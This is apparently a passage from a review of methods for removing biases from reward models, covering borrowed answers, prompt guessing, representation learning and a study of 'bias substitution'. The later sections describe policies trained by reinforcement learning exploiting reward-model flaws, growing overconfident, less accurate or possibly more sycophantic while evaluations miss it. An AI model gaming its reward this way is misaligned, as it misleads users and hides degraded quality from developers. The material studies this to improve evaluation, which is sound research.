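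On real data, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each prompt, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The ties contributed little. Policies trained with them had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent without them and 33.5 per cent with the ordinary reward model. Most of the gain must therefore come from the pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt.

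Those pairs train the model to reward relevance, which is only part of quality. A wrong solution to the given mathematics problem is labelled better than a correct solution to a different one. Two answers to the wrong prompt are labelled a tie, even if one is polite and well written and the other is rude and garbled, so the ties also discourage the model from rewarding good writing in general. The original pairs still reward correctness and good writing, but they make up less than a third of the final data.

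### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also avoid naming the bias. They reason that if an answer does what the prompt asks, a reader should be able to work out the prompt from the answer. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models, and trained a small network, the decoder, to predict a prompt's embedding from any of its answers. Because the four answers share a purpose but differ in style, the decoder should learn to ignore style.

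The squared error of the prediction, s, measures how poorly an answer fits its prompt. The researchers add it to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected))

The constant k sets the strength of the added term. When the chosen answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the term is negative, which raises the loss and gives the pair more influence on training. Pairs whose chosen answer fits worse have less influence. If the model is flexible enough, the effect is the same as subtracting k · s from the ordinary score.

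The decoder was good at recognising padding and flattery. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote chosen answers to be longer or more sycophantic, the original had the lower error 87.7 per cent of the time. But the chosen answer had a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the error adds information missing from the labels. It also means that the error barely helps predict which of two ordinary answers people will prefer.

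With this loss, the average accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma-2 rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent on RewardBench, with each category weighted by its number of pairs. Lu and colleagues also trained a model with borrowed answers, and it scored 85.9 per cent. The table gives accuracy by category before and after each repair.

| Category | Borrowed answers, Liu and colleagues | Borrowed answers, Lu and colleagues | Guessing the prompt, Lu and colleagues |
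|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% → 96.5% | 96.4% → 97.2% | 96.4% → 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% → 65.6% | 63.4% → 68.0% | 63.4% → 68.9% |
| Safety | 78.5% → 83.9% | 89.7% → 81.0% | 89.7% → 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% → 90.6% | 82.9% → 91.4% | 82.9% → 89.9% |

Borrowed answers helped with safety and hurt reasoning in the original experiment, but hurt safety and helped with reasoning in the replication. In the replication, Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data and a different kind of reward model, and either change could explain the difference. Accuracy on difficult chat, where the worse answer often has an attractive style, rises in all three columns, so that gain is the most convincing.

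Rewarding a model for doing what the prompt asks can conflict with safety, because the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Lu and colleagues therefore ignore the decoder's error when the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, as it does in about 7 per cent of the training pairs.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model preferred answers that stayed on topic. GPT-4o-mini wrote two long versions of each answer, one that stayed on the question and one that wandered from it but remained polite and fluent. On general helpfulness prompts, the ordinary reward model favoured the on-topic version 50.0 per cent of the time, and the repaired model 64.2 per cent. Between long and short versions with the same content, the ordinary model favoured one length in about three quarters of pairs, while the repaired model favoured each length almost equally often.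 Choosing the best of eight answers with the repaired model raised the length-adjusted win rate only slightly, from 48.3 to 49.9 per cent.

Borrowed answers and prompt guessing share a weakness that matters for templates tied to a topic. Both treat a feature as unwanted only if it is unrelated to the prompt. In the invented audit counts from earlier, 40 per cent of film answers and 5 per cent of cooking answers used a certain template. Suppose a developer sets film answers against cooking answers under a film prompt. The film answer always wins, and when only one of the two has the template, it is the film answer 93 per cent of the time:

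(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

Under a cooking prompt, the template would nearly always appear in the losing answer. A model that can learn separate weights for each topic might therefore learn to reward the template in film answers and penalise it in cooking answers, even if readers don't care about it in either. Prompt guessing could have the same effect, since a template typical of film answers helps the decoder guess that the prompt was about films. These repairs could strengthen the kind of link between syntax and topic that a developer wanted to remove, though neither team tested this.

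### Separating wanted from unwanted variables

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the unwanted information before the text reaches the reward model. They assume that a few hidden variables generate each text and that the reward should depend on only some of them. They prove that, with unlimited data, one could identify the wanted variables as a group, which is enough to train a reward model on them alone.

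Their first theorem assumes that the developer can measure the unwanted attribute, for example by recording whether a text mentions colour. It also requires that:

- the text determines all the hidden variables,
- the wanted variables are statistically independent of the measured attribute,
- the unwanted variables change with the attribute, so that no event involving them is equally likely at all its values.

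A second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of the measurement. Each annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights must vary enough between annotators. Every wanted variable must influence all annotators, and no unwanted variable may influence all of them. The method then treats whatever the annotators share as wanted, so it would count numbered lists as wanted if every annotator liked them. The researchers tested only the first approach, so a developer who copied their experiments would still have to name the bias.

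They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs the text. They divide the numbers into two groups and penalise any statistical dependence between the first group and the measured attribute. The reward model is a small network that uses only the first group.

Their test of concept bias used Amazon reviews of shoes. The prompt asked whether a review was positive or negative, with the right label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative reviews mentioned size, so a model could find the right label without understanding the reviewer's opinion. In the test data, the researchers varied how often the concepts matched the labels and recorded the lowest accuracy.

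| Reward model trained on | Lowest accuracy | Average bias score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text embeddings | 31% | – |
| All the autoencoder's variables | 55% | 0.42 |
| The unwanted variables | 53% | 0.40 |
| The wanted variables | 60% | 0.15 |

A model that scored answers at random had a lowest accuracy of 49 per cent. Most of the improvement in accuracy, from 31 to 55 per cent, came from using the autoencoder. Separating the variables added only 5 points but greatly reduced the measured bias.

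The low final accuracy may result from the experiment's design. The theorem requires the wanted variables to be independent of the concept, but the reviewer's opinion was not, because positive reviews in the training data went with colour and negative ones with size. A method that removed everything related to colour and size would therefore also remove most of the evidence about opinion. The same difficulty arises whenever better answers contain an unwanted feature more often, which is also one of the conditions that lead reward models to favour that feature.

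### When the bias moves elsewhere

All these repairs look successful on at least some tests of the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a successful repair of one feature can lead a policy to exploit another. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using scores from a Skywork reward model with a penalty for length:

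reward = r(x, answer) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ and repeated each run four times.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which shows the penalty caused both changes.

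The length penalty plausibly increased overconfidence because expressions of doubt take up space. When each token is penalised, leaving out "I'm not certain, but" directly raises the reward, and reward models often favour confident answers anyway. However, the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room to work towards the right fact. The penalty was fixed in advance rather than matched to this reward model's length bias, so it may have discouraged useful length too.

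Substitution requires at least two unwanted features that are correlated with each other. Each must also partly predict quality, so that the reward model can learn to use it, and the policy must be able to produce more of the second feature. Lamparth and colleagues found such a correlation between length and sycophancy. They studied 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although their own training runs showed no significant change in it.

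### Why tests of the reward model miss it

Most evaluations score a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained on the reward writes new ones. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(probability under the starting policy) · e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose a repaired reward model gives short, overconfident answers 2 points more than short, careful ones, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by e², or about 7.4. If overconfident answers make up 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's output, their share rises to only 0.7 per cent. If they make up 30 per cent, it rises to 76 per cent. The reward model is the same in both cases, so testing it on a fixed set of answers would give the same result.

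Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, repair and test data but different starting policies. One ends in success, one in better answers with a side effect on another unwanted feature, one in substitution and one in plain overcorrection. An evaluator can't distinguish the cases using any score computed from the test data, even if they know the true quality of every test answer. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

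Accuracy also does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a repair doubled every score, all rankings would stay the same, but the gap in the example would grow from 2 to 4 points. The share of overconfident answers would then rise from 30 to 96 per cent.

The researchers found similar problems when they retested a published calibration method that removes the overall relationship between length and score. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. A developer who checked only the overall correlation would have thought the bias was gone. The researchers also retested the method from *One Bias After Another* that removes internal directions, and it still improved the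 selected answers for four of the five reward models.

### What would show that a bias is gone

An evaluation has to compare the outputs of policies optimised against the original reward model with those of policies optimised against the repaired one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using each reward model for best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, then measuring the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature on a list fixed in advance. They sort the possible outcomes as follows.

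| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This table understates how much the direction of a change matters. If a repair for length also made a policy less sycophantic, that change would count as a side effect or a substitution, even though most developers would welcome it.

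Lamparth and colleagues advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, testing two or more unrelated starting policies, and reporting how the repair changed the scale of the scores. They surveyed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported enough to establish that a repair had worked. Twelve showed that answers improved but didn't measure the other features. Even a complete report would cover only the features on its list, and true quality is hard to measure outside subjects such as mathematics.

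For a syntactic template, the list should include other templates that serve the same purpose. A policy that no longer earns reward for "not X, but Y" might switch to "X rather than Y", and a developer who counted only the first construction would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. The developer should also count templates separately for each topic. If a repair made a template rarer in cooking answers but more common in film answers, the overall average might not change.
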